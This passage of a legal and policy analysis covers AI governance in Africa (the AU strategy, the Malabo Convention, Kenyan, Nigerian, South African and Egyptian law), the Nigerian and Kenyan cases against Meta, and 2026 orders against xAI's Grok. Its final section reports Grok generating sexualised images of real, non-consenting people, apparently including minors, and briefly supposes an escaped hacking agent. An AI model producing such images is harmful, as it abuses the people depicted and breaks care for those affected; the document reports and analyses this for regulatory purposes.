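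The African Union's AI strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, from 2025 to 2026, governments were to write national strategies, create governance bodies and raise money. The AU will review progress in 2027 and start the core projects in 2028.

The AU leaves the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for all this to its members. It asks them to check whether existing laws, including consumer law, can deal with harm from AI, and to fill any gaps. It also wants independent national bodies that enforce standards and give victims access to redress. The AU offers training, advice and model laws, but a state that does nothing faces no penalty. According to the AU, only six members had a stand-alone AI strategy when it adopted its own.

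### Safety, harm and liability in the Strategy

The Strategy's safety section starts from computer security. It describes a safe system as one that keeps out malicious users, prevents data breaches and recovers quickly from any that occur. A health app could meet that description and still tell an arthritis patient to take methotrexate every day, although the drug is normally taken weekly for arthritis and daily doses can be fatal.

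The section then lists three kinds of threat from generative AI: digital threats such as cyberattacks and fraud, political threats such as fake media, and physical threats as AI enters critical infrastructure and military systems. The AU took the list from a 2023 British government paper. That paper also warned that generative AI could help violent groups gather knowledge about chemical and biological weapons, but the AU's safety section does not mention this. Elsewhere, the AU recommends that its Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on "existential risks of AI", but it does not propose what Africa should argue for.

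One proposal in the AU's Strategy resembles a safety rule for frontier developers. A regional AI Ethics Board would review applications from research groups that plan new, large-scale systems with a significant effect on African societies, a description that fits frontier models quite well. But the Strategy does not require anyone to apply, and a developer in San Francisco would have no reason to volunteer.

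The AU's strategy mentions liability once, in a list of risks, where it refers to "liability issues" that arise when AI takes over human tasks. It does not recommend a rule on who should pay or what a victim should have to prove. It suggests that states may need to update their laws to compensate people for algorithmic discrimination and loss of privacy. It also recommends public registers of AI systems that would record incidents and explain how to complain. A register would help a claimant show that a company knew about earlier errors.

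### Progress and money by late 2026

By December 2026 the first phase was nearly over, and the AU had issued more declarations than it had set up institutions. Its Peace and Security Council adopted a communiqué on AI on 16 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence*). In February the AU Commission had signed an agreement with Google on AI and cloud infrastructure, which the African Union (2026) presented as a step towards "sovereign digital capacity". Google may well supply useful infrastructure, but the agreement also makes the AU a partner of a frontier developer that its members may one day have to regulate.

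Governments announced the largest sum, a 60-billion-dollar fund, as part of a separate initiative at a summit in Kigali. The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed there on 4 April, endorsed an Africa AI Council. Nine months later, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026), the fund was still largely unimplemented, with no formula for contributions, and the council had no settled structure. Many of the governments that would have to contribute are heavily in debt.

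The African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme have made more progress with a 10-billion-dollar AI initiative, which they were moving from launch to delivery in October (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*). A month later, the bank warned that Africa was gaining little from the global boom in AI investment (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*).

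Almost none of this money is for regulators. The Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan legal policy organisation, proposed a five-year, $200 million fund to strengthen AI governance in Africa, according to iAfrica (2026). That is one three-hundredth of the sum governments hoped to raise for AI itself.

### The Malabo Convention

Africa's closest equivalent to a binding continental AI rule is the AU Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention, which the AU adopted in June 2014. It requires states to pass laws on electronic commerce, personal data and cybercrime. Article 14 also protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates them personally. This would cover a bank that rejects loan applicants using only a model's output, but not a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

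The Convention needed 15 ratifications and took almost nine years to get them. It entered into force on 8 June 2023, 30 days after Mauritania became the 15th state to ratify it, according to PrivacyTools' *Malabo Convention*. Those 15 states were just over a quarter of the AU's members and did not include Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa or Egypt. Few other states had ratified it by 2025.

An AI treaty on the same schedule, adopted in 2028, would take effect in about 2037 and might still not bind the largest markets. African states can move faster. Their free trade agreement needed 22 ratifications and entered into force in May 2019, 14 months after they signed it. But the trade agreement promised members better access to each other's markets, whereas an AI treaty would mostly require them to spend money on supervision.

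National data protection laws have spread much further than the Convention. The Lawyers Hub counts around 45 African countries with such laws and 39 with a working authority. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect these laws to play a key role in regulating AI. The AU might therefore achieve more with a good model law on AI that states can copy than with a treaty they have to ratify.

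### Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt

| Country | Main AI text and its status | Would it bind foreign developers? | Liability to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | AI Bill 2026; a Senate committee has recommended dropping it | Unclear | Fines and prison terms, which would not compensate anyone |
| Nigeria | Digital economy bill with AI provisions, before the National Assembly at the start of 2026 | Probably, if they earn revenue in Nigeria | Mainly fines |
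| South Africa | Draft national policy, withdrawn in April 2026 | No | No binding rule |
| Egypt | National strategy for 2025 to 2030 | No | No binding rule |

Kenya came closest to a general AI law. Senator Karen Nyamu's bill would have sorted AI systems into four risk levels, partly following the European model. Most duties would have applied to high-risk systems in fields such as finance and healthcare (Capital FM's *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems* (2026)). An AI Commissioner would have registered and audited systems. Companies would have faced fines of up to 5 million shillings (about 39,000 dollars) or a percentage of turnover, and offences such as harmful deepfakes would have carried up to two years in prison.

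The Kenyan Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October because it feared that the penalties would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, finds this concern reasonable, since much of Kenya's AI sector consists of start-ups that adapt open-source tools on thin margins. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported on 4 December that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill until there is a national policy. The Senate could still overrule its committee, but that seems unlikely.

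The committee's objection does not apply to frontier developers, which can afford lawyers. A narrower bill could have exempted small firms and kept duties for companies that supply general-purpose models. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya and gives people a right to compensation for breaches, but the Act is little help when the harm does not involve personal data.

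Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would let regulators supervise high-risk AI. Press reports in January 2026 described fines of up to 10 million naira (about 7,000 dollars) or 2 per cent of a provider's Nigerian revenue. Only the revenue-based fine would be significant for a developer with many Nigerian customers. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 already applies to foreign companies that handle the data of people in Nigeria, and its competition and consumer act of 2018 already makes suppliers liable for damage from defective goods or from services. Nigerian regulators have used such laws against Meta.

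South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy after readers found references in it that AI had invented. This did not change anyone's legal rights, because even a finished policy would not have bound companies without a statute.

Egypt's second AI strategy, from January 2025, is an economic plan that aims for 42.7 billion dollars a year from AI and a workforce of 30,000 specialists. A person harmed by AI would have to use general law, such as article 67 of the Commercial Code of 1999, which makes producers and distributors liable to anyone who proves that a defect in a product caused bodily or material damage. The claimant need not prove carelessness, but in a chatbot case would have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product.

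### Section 61 of South Africa's Consumer Protection Act

South African courts long refused to create strict product liability. In 2003 the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case of a woman who blamed a defective anaesthetic for the paralysis of her arm after an operation. The court held that only Parliament could make manufacturers liable without fault, and Parliament did so in section 61 of the Consumer Protection Act of 2008.

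Under section 61, the producer, importer, distributor and retailer of goods are jointly liable for harm from unsafe or defective goods or from inadequate warnings, even if none of them was negligent. The section covers death, injury, illness and property damage, including any resulting economic loss. A distributor or retailer is not liable if it could not reasonably be expected to have discovered the defect. Producers and importers do not have this defence, and the Act does not excuse them for dangers that science could not yet have revealed.

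The Act also avoids the dispute over whether software is a product or a service, which claimants face in India and Malaysia. It defines goods to include "information, data, software, code" and other intangible products encoded on any medium, as well as a licence to use them. A business that provides access to goods as part of a service counts as their supplier, and this description fits the operator of a health app well.

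If the methotrexate patient lived in Durban, he would have to prove that the app was defective, under much the same test as in Europe, and that the wrong dose injured him. As in Brazil, he would not have to explain the error, and the operator would be liable even if it had tested the app carefully. If the app was free, the operator might argue that it had not supplied anything, because the Act requires "consideration". But the Act defines consideration very widely, to include indirect benefits, so a court could still protect him, as in Brazil.

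The patient's claim against the Californian developer is harder. The Act defines a producer as someone who makes goods within South Africa, or who puts its name or trademark on them. If the app does not carry the developer's brand, he would have to argue that the developer is an importer, which includes anyone who causes goods to enter the country for supply. Downloadable software fits that definition. A model that stays on an American server fits it less well, although he could argue that the goods are the answers, which reach his phone. No South African court seems to have decided the question.

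Section 61 is weaker for bystanders. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Appeal rejected a claim under it by a cyclist who had touched a low-hanging power line, because he was not a consumer of Eskom, the electricity company. India's Supreme Court had held an electricity board liable in a very similar accident. If the escaped hacking agent from the Curitiba example shut down a hospital in Johannesburg, the patients would probably have to prove that the developer was at fault.

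### Development first or frontier risk first

Several African researchers have argued for the priorities the AU chose. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian cognitive scientist, wrote in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that AI imported from Western companies is poorly suited to African problems, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese AI expert who sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, said in 2024 that the biggest threat to Africa from AI was colonisation by multinational companies. On this view, data and computing power are partly a safety measure, because a country that cannot build or examine AI has to accept what others sell it.

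Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan researcher, and colleagues argue the opposite in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024). They say such systems could arrive soon and affect these countries severely, so their governments should prepare now. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues, proposes an African AI safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages. No African country had such an institute when they wrote, although Kenya belongs to the international network of them. Adams had contributed to the Strategy, so the two camps overlap.

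Birhane and Ndiaye are right that dependence is already a problem, but computing power would do little to reduce the danger from models that others have already released. A hospital in Accra needs defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks whether or not Ghana trains its own models. Preparing for such attacks costs far less than building data centres, so the AU could do it without giving up its development plans. The Strategy already provides for a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, and the AU could tell the centre to start with frontier models.

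## Nigerian and Kenyan cases against Meta

Nigerian regulators and Kenyan claimants have brought cases against Meta that test whether African states can enforce their law against large foreign technology companies. The cases concern Meta's platform business, which includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, though the company also develops AI models. Nigeria fined Meta 220 million dollars and seems to have collected the money. Kenyan courts have refused to dismiss claims against Meta even though it has no office in the country, but more than four years after the first suit they have not held a trial.

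### Nigeria's investigation of WhatsApp

In January 2021 WhatsApp announced new privacy terms covering how it shares data with its parent company. Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) opened an investigation that May. According to the FCCPC's press statement *Violations* (2025), it ran the investigation jointly with the data protection regulator for 38 months. The statement gives 2020 as the starting year, but counting back 38 months from the final order of July 2024 gives May 2021, which is also the date in Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal upheld FCCPC's ruling against Meta and WhatsApp*.

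Meta proposed remedies in April 2024, but the commission found them inadequate and issued its final order on 18 July, according to ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024). The violations included transferring Nigerians' data abroad without authorisation, discrimination, and tying, which means making people accept one thing to get another, according to the law firm Templars (2024). The commission found discrimination because Meta had given Nigerians less control over their data than it gave users in other countries with similar laws. It also found that Meta had not filed a required data protection audit for two years, according to ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million for violating data protection and consumer rights*.

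The penalty rests on the competition and consumer protection act of 2018 and regulations made under it, according to TechCabal's *Meta will appeal $220 million FCCPC fine, disagrees with data privacy claims* (2024). The choice of statute mattered because the act allows penalties of up to 10 per cent of turnover, while Nigeria's data protection law caps them at 2 per cent of Nigerian revenue.

Meta gave the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal 22 reasons to overturn the penalty. It argued that the commission's demands were vague, technically impossible in the time allowed and unsupported by Nigerian law, according to Nairametrics (2025). On 25 April 2025 the tribunal rejected nearly all of Meta's arguments. It set aside one of the commission's orders for lack of a legal basis, but upheld the penalty, added 35,000 dollars for the cost of the investigation and gave Meta 60 days to pay.

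Meta disputed the commission's authority over privacy, but the tribunal held that the act lets the commission protect consumers even in industries that have their own regulator. This is the tribunal's most useful finding for AI, because by the same reasoning the commission could investigate a chatbot without waiting for Nigeria to pass an AI law. Offering WhatsApp for free did not protect Meta, whereas a free chatbot may fall outside India's consumer statute.

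### The threat to leave and the settlements

In a separate case, the data protection commission fined Meta 32.8 million dollars in February 2025, mainly for using Nigerians' personal data for targeted advertising without their explicit consent. It also ordered Meta to change its practices, and one order would have required Meta to get approval before moving personal data out of Nigeria. Meta challenged the decision in the Federal High Court in Abuja. A third fine, from the advertising regulator, brought the total fines Meta faced to about 290 million dollars.

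Meta then warned in a court filing that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid enforcement. Press Council's *Meta threatens to exit Nigeria after $290m fine for ‘violations’* covers the threat and Meta's plan to appeal the tribunal's ruling. The FCCPC called the threat a calculated attempt to sway public opinion and pointed out that Meta had paid larger penalties elsewhere without leaving.

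Meta stayed in Nigeria, and in October 2025 lawyers for both sides told the court in Abuja that they were settling the data protection case. Meta also seems to have paid the 220 million dollar penalty that year, though it is unclear whether it received any concessions in return. If it paid in full, Nigeria collected a large penalty from a foreign technology company within about 18 months of imposing it.

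The $220 million fine was small for Meta, at roughly half a day of its worldwide revenue in 2024. Techpoint Africa's *Meta must pay $220M fine in 60 days for discriminatory practices* puts the number of affected users at over 51 million, so the fine comes to about four dollars each. Administrative penalties go to the state, so the users received none of the money, and Nigerians who wanted compensation would have to sue separately.

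### The Nairobi moderators

Meta's contractor Sama ran a centre in Nairobi where workers from several African countries reviewed Facebook posts, including videos of killings and child abuse. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a South African who had worked there, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court. He alleged human trafficking, poor mental health support and union-busting.

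When Meta ended the contract in early 2023, about 185 moderators also sued. They claimed their dismissal was unfair and that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. They are seeking $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. They also allege that moderators in Kenya earned about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 in Europe and the United States. Meta denies employing them, and the companies reject the claims about working conditions.

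Meta's main defence was that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it was incorporated in Delaware and Ireland, did no business in Kenya and was not subject to the Kenyan Constitution. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users and that Meta earned revenue from them and paid Kenya's digital service tax. She cited an Australian ruling that Valve, an American video game company, carried on business in Australia through its online customers.

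On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both suits. According to Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the judges held that whether Meta did virtual business in Kenya, and whether it employed the moderators, were questions of fact for a full trial. Meta had not filed an affidavit to support its version. Kenyan courts can hear such cases, but Meta may still win on these questions at trial.

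Toussaint Nothias, an academic at New York University, gives the moderators' side a little too much credit when he writes that Mutemi's argument about Meta's Kenyan operations convinced the labour court in February 2023. The passage of that ruling quoted by the Court of Appeal is based on a narrower point, fairness to Motaung, who did not yet have permission to serve papers on Meta abroad. Motaung received that permission in January 2024, 20 months after he sued.

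An appeal has also weakened the moderators' biggest victory. In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya called Meta their "true employer". In *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the suits, welcomed this as probably a world first. Ongaya also ordered Meta to provide medical and psychological care. The Court of Appeal later set aside his orders because he had made final orders at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*.

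In between, Meta agreed to mediation under a former chief justice, Willy Mutunga. The mediation failed, and Mutemi accused the companies of stalling. The moderators then asked the labour court to hold Meta in contempt because they had not been paid despite court orders in their favour. The judge refused in December 2023, finding that Meta had used lawful measures, according to JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta* (2023).

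### The Ethiopian claimants

The third suit concerns Facebook's recommendation algorithm, so it is closer to a claim about AI. Two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, filed it in Kenya's High Court in December 2022 with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that works on constitutional law. Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead outside his home in November 2021, three weeks after Facebook posts began to target him as a Tigrayan. Tekle, who worked for Amnesty International, says false accusations on Facebook made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia.

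The petitioners in the Kenyan case argue that Facebook's algorithm promoted incitement during the Tigray war and that Meta protected African users less well than users elsewhere. They want Meta to hire more moderators who speak the relevant languages and to create a fund for victims, which allAfrica puts at $2.4 billion and Nothias at $1.6 billion.

Meta argued that its terms of service send disputes to American courts and that it had no employees in Kenya. On 3 April 2025 the High Court refused to strike out the case. According to Kenya Law's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), the judge reasoned that moderators based in Kenya may have acted, or failed to act, in ways that affected human rights elsewhere. The killing happened in Ethiopia, so the Nairobi centre was the main link to Kenya. The claimants filed while moderators still worked there, three months before Sama stopped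 the work.

The judge also asked the chief justice to appoint at least three judges to hear the case, because it raised unsettled questions of public importance. One is how far platforms should be held accountable for human rights violations that result from their use of AI. Another is whether Kenyan courts have jurisdiction over digital decisions made in Kenya that cause harm abroad. Meta lost on jurisdiction, but the larger bench will probably have to reconsider it.

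### Where the Kenyan suits stand

| Suit | Filed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung | May 2022 | Joined with the moderators' suit; no trial yet |
| About 185 moderators | March 2023 | In April 2026 the court summoned a Meta director for cross-examination; no trial yet |
| Meareg, Tekle and the Katiba Institute | December 2022 | Due in court on 12 November over new evidence; no trial yet |
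| 30 former Sama workers | Reported in August 2026 | Early stage |

The summons is progress for the moderators because Meta can no longer rely only on the affidavit that the director, Laura O'Hanlon, swore for it. The moderators say the affidavit misleads the court about Meta's part in hiring and dismissing them (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). In the Ethiopian case, Meta opposes the claimants' request to add evidence (Gathimba, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, 2026).

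The newest suit is directly about AI. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes workers who labelled training material for Meta's AI, including video from its smart glasses. They say the videos included sexual content and real violence, and that non-disclosure agreements kept them from speaking about it. They want 3.6 billion shillings (about 28 million dollars), or 100 million each, though 100 million each for 30 people would total only 3 billion.

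### What made action possible

The cases against Meta relied on laws that are not specific to AI. Nigeria used its general consumer and competition statute, and the Kenyan claimants used the Constitution of 2010, which binds private companies as well as the state. The Constitution also lets organisations such as the Katiba Institute sue in the public interest and lets courts order any appropriate remedy, including compensation.

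In Nigeria, two state agencies shared the investigation. The FCCPC kept its expertise when its leadership changed. Babatunde Irukera, who headed the commission during most of the investigation, represented it as a lawyer before the tribunal. The case was also manageable because much of the evidence was in published privacy terms, which officials could compare with the terms Meta offered elsewhere. Checking whether an AI model can help someone attack a bank's network would take technical staff and access to the model, so the WhatsApp case does not prove that the commission could do it.

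The Kenyan cases relied on private groups. Foxglove backed the moderators and the Ethiopian claimants, the same Kenyan law firm acted for both, and about 80 organisations supported Motaung when Meta and Sama asked the court to stop him speaking to the press. The Ethiopian claimants can also use internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. A patient harmed by a chatbot would rarely have this kind of help.

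Gathimba argues that the Kenyan government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. It has reason to worry about those jobs, since Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026 after Meta ended another contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). The Oversight Lab, an African technology accountability group, wants the government to regulate outsourcing more tightly and to investigate the companies (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

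The size of its market was probably Nigeria's greatest advantage. The country had 154 million active internet subscriptions in 2022, and Meta earns advertising revenue there. Paying about four dollars per affected user cost Meta less than abandoning those users would have. A smaller state with the same statute and equally good lawyers would have had less bargaining power.

### Collecting a Kenyan judgment

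Nobody has tested whether a Kenyan court could make Meta pay. The company has no office in Kenya and may have few assets there to seize. The claimants might then have to enforce a judgment in California, as the Indian government expected to enforce a Bhopal judgment in New York. Kenya could put pressure on Meta through its local advertising revenue, but no court has tried this. A settlement seems more likely than forced collection, and the failed mediation suggests Meta will not offer much until a trial is close.

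The outcome in Nigeria doesn't settle the question for private claimants. A moderator who wins a judgment can only try to collect the money, whereas a regulator can threaten the company's future business with further orders and penalties.

### Frontier developers without local staff

The Nigerian reasoning would apply fairly well to a frontier developer that sells chatbot subscriptions. The 2018 act covers companies that supply services into Nigeria, even if they have no office there. The FCCPC could ask why Nigerian subscribers have less control over their conversations than European ones, much as it did with WhatsApp. It could also try to extend the discrimination argument to safety, for example if a developer tested its safeguards in English and French but not in Hausa. That would be a new step, because the WhatsApp case was about data rights.

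The threat to leave would be more credible from such a developer than from Meta. A company earning a hypothetical 20 million dollars a year in Nigeria would not pay 220 million to stay. The commission would have to set a penalty in proportion to the local market, and that penalty might be too small to change how the company builds its models.

In Kenya the strongest argument against Meta was that people in Nairobi had done its work. A developer with no staff in Africa may still face the same argument if it uses contractors there. In 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, whose workers labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a safety filter. Similar workers could sue a developer in the labour court, using the Meta moderators' arguments about who really controlled their work.

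A developer with no contractors in Kenya would face a different claim. If the arthritis patient lived in Nairobi, paid for a Californian developer's chatbot and was injured by taking methotrexate every day on its advice, the injury would connect the case to Kenya without a moderation centre there. Kenya's procedural rules allow a claimant to serve papers abroad over a wrong committed in Kenya, and within about four months the High Court let the Ethiopian claimants serve Meta in California.

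The developer's terms of service could cause the patient more trouble. The Ethiopian claimants could answer Meta's clause on American courts by saying that their case was about fundamental rights, and Meareg was not complaining about his own use of Facebook. The patient's claim, however, arises from his own subscription. He could rely on the Constitution's consumer rights, which include protection of health and safety, but no Kenyan ruling against Meta establishes that these rights would defeat such a clause in a paid contract.

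His claim is even harder if he used a Kenyan company's health app and the developer only sold that company access to its model. The developer would argue, as Meta did, that it does no business in Kenya with people like him. The Court of Appeal left that question to the moderators' trial. Until a court answers it, the patient would do better to sue the Kenyan company, which has an address in Nairobi but probably much less money.

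## Orders against Grok in Asia and Brazil in 2026

In early January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, including minors, on request. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked it. India threatened X, the social network under the same ownership, with the loss of its safe harbour, and Brazil relied on data protection and consumer law. These orders concerned content generated by a frontier developer's own model, unlike the cases against Meta. xAI changed Grok within weeks, but investigators found that it was still producing such images in June.

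### The images

Grok answers users on its own website and app and inside X. In 2025 Musk's company launched Grok Imagine, an image and video tool with a "spicy mode" for sexualised content, according to C-Level Folha's *Oregon e Virgínia processam SpaceX por imagens sexualizadas geradas por IA* (2026). In late December users began asking Grok to alter photographs of other people, and the results appeared publicly on X. The people pictured had not agreed to this, and some did not use X.

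Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced differ widely. *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of more than 3 million in the 11 days from 29 December, about 23,000 of which seemed to show minors. An earlier press estimate of one image a minute would give about 16,000 over the same period. The two probably measured different things, as the first may cover everything Grok generated and the second only what appeared in public replies.

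### What the five governments ordered

The table counts days from 29 December 2025, when the campaign group's count starts.

| Country | Body and legal power | Measure | Days | What the company did | How the measure ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | IT ministry (MeitY); due diligence duties under the IT Act and IT Rules | Notice of 2 January to remove unlawful content and report within 72 hours | 4 | Reportedly admitted mistakes, blocked posts and deleted accounts | No penalty announced |
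| Indonesia | Communication and digital ministry (Komdigi); Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Block from 10 January; X summoned | 12 | Wrote to the ministry about its safeguards | Access apparently restored around 1 February, on conditions |
| Malaysia | Communications regulator (MCMC); section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Notices on 3 and 8 January; block from 11 January | 5 (notice), 13 (block) | Pointed to its reporting tools, then confirmed new safeguards | Lifted on 23 January after a meeting with X |
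| Philippines | Technology department (DICT), with the cybercrime centre and telecoms regulator; child protection law and other statutes | Block from 16 January | 18 | Promised to remove image manipulation | Lifted on 21 January, with continued monitoring |
| Brazil | Federal prosecutors, consumer secretariat and data protection agency; consumer, data protection, internet and child protection law | Recommendation on 20 January; binding orders on 11 February | 22 (recommendation), 44 (orders) | Reported a worldwide block, removed posts and suspended accounts | Investigations continued |

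Britain and the European Union acted at about the same time but did not block Grok. The British regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, two days after Indonesia's block. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to TozziniFreire's *Boletim Cybernews*, and opened a formal investigation on 26 January.

### Blocking in Southeast Asia

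Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). The ministry did not need court approval for the block. It relied on a 2020 regulation that makes platforms responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems (Marketing-Interactive, 2026).

Before restricting Grok, Malaysia's regulator, MCMC, demanded technical protections, but X's two replies relied mainly on user reporting tools. According to SoyaCincau's *MCMC Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (2026), the regulator objected that reporting tools do not deal with risks that come from the design of the AI tool itself. The objection is sound, because a victim can report an image only after somebody has made it and she has found it, and others may have copied it by then.

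MCMC restored access to Grok on 23 January, two days after X's representatives met the regulator and the communications ministry. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes MCMC's statement that X had confirmed the required safeguards were in place. The regulator does not seem to have published test results, so outsiders could not check the claim.

The Philippines blocked Grok for only five days. Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures* lists the government's reasons, which included a breach of the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009. Congress had replaced that law in 2022 with a broader one on the online sexual abuse of children, but citing the old law seems to have had no consequences, because the developer offered changes instead of contesting the block. The cybercrime centre announced that Grok's platform would no longer use "any content manipulation",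 according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). The government also carried out a technical assessment across several agencies (Newsbytes.PH, *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments*, 2026), but five days is a short time to test a tool whose users keep finding new ways to phrase requests.

### India's threat to the safe harbour

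MeitY acted first. On 29 December it told all intermediaries to review how they moderated content, according to JurisHour. Four days later it sent X's chief compliance officer in India a notice specifically about Grok. It ordered X to take down unlawful content without destroying evidence and to act against the users responsible. It also warned that X could lose its protection under section 79 if it failed to comply, according to LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of Grok AI* (2026). The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology Orders X to Remove Obscene Content* (2026) gives 5 January as the deadline for X's reply.

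The threat to X's safe harbour was serious for its social network, but it had little bearing on the images, because section 79 probably does not protect what a platform's own chatbot makes. The ministry also cannot cancel the safe harbour, because a court decides whether it applies when somebody sues or prosecutes the platform.

In the second week of January, the Indian press reported, citing officials, that X had accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted about 600 accounts. These steps dealt with existing images but did not prevent Grok from making more.

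### Brazil's data protection and consumer law

Brazil acted more slowly but asked for much more. Between 14 and 16 January, the data protection agency, the ANPD, received complaints from Erika Hilton, a member of Congress, the consumer association Idec and the children's organisation Instituto Alana. Its staff had already started testing Grok on 9 January, using photographs of a colleague and no images of children. Grok would not show an unblurred nude image of a named person, but when staff uploaded a real photograph, it changed the person's clothes and put them in a sexualised setting.

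The agency tested free versions at two web addresses, one of which, grokimagine.ai, does not look like an official xAI site. The agency's technical note does not specify which address altered the photograph. That weakens the test as evidence against X, although journalists had already reported the same problem.

In that note, ANPD (2026) reasons that a synthetic image is personal data whenever it refers to an identifiable person, so generating the image counts as processing that person's data and needs a legal basis. This protects people who have never used Grok. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a named person would also be processing personal data, and Brazil's data protection law could apply even if nobody could prove financial loss. IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil* considers whether such images are also biometric data, which the law treats as sensitive.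 The agency did not need to settle this, because processing ordinary personal data also requires a lawful purpose, and people do not post holiday photographs for strangers to sexualise.

On 20 January the federal prosecutors (MPF), the consumer secretariat (Senacon) and the ANPD sent X's Brazilian subsidiary a joint recommendation. MPF, Senacon and ANPD asked X to do the following:

- stop Grok at once from making such images, on every plan and in every version
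- set up procedures within 30 days to find and delete existing images
- suspend the accounts involved and send monthly reports from the end of February
- give people a way to complain about the misuse of their data
- write an impact report on the data processing behind the image tool

X had until 27 January to confirm that it had done the first of these and to provide a timetable for the rest. According to some press reports, X had 30 days to stop the images, but that period applied only to the deletion procedures.

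The agencies called X a "co-author" of the images, because a user supplies the prompt and X's tool produces the picture. They therefore doubted that X could use the safe harbour in the Marco Civil. No court had ruled on that argument, but three Brazilian authorities now back it. The agencies also cited two grounds in consumer law. Suppliers must prevent harm as well as pay for it, and X was advertising rules against non-consensual nudity while offering a tool that produced it.

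X Brasil replied that it was legally separate from X Corp. and from xAI, which runs Grok, and that it could not change how the platform worked. It also argued that Grok's account on X was like any other user's. Yasmin Curzi, a Brazilian legal researcher quoted by Dias, called this argument very weak, since X promotes Grok and has built it into the network. She is right, because Grok is the company's own product. Brazilian courts have rejected the separate-companies argument before, including in the 2024 dispute that led to X's suspension in Brazil.

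X reported that it had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts. On 11 February the authorities found this evidence inadequate because their own preliminary tests still produced sexualised images. The ANPD and Senacon then issued binding orders for X to stop the images and to prove within five business days that the safeguards worked, and the prosecutors required monthly reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). The authorities threatened fines and lawsuits if X failed to comply.

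The ANPD already had a risk assessment from an earlier inquiry into how X used people's data to train Grok. In it, X's safety team rated the overall risk as minimal. But the safeguards it described covered text, and X gave those answers before Grok could generate video or audio. An assessment is of little use if the company can later add a far riskier function without updating it. Brazil's AI bill would require updates for high-risk systems, but its high-risk list does not clearly include image generators.

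### Changes worldwide and in one country

The company made at least four changes in January:

| Date | Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers | Worldwide |
| Mid-January | Blocked some sexualised edits of real people | Countries where such images are illegal |
| 20 January, according to X | Blocked non-consensual images of real people for all users | Worldwide |
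| 21 January | Promised to remove deepfake and pornographic features | The Philippine market |

The paywall followed the notices from India and Malaysia, but criticism was also coming from Europe, so those notices alone cannot explain it. It was a strange safeguard, because paying users can harm people as easily as non-paying ones.

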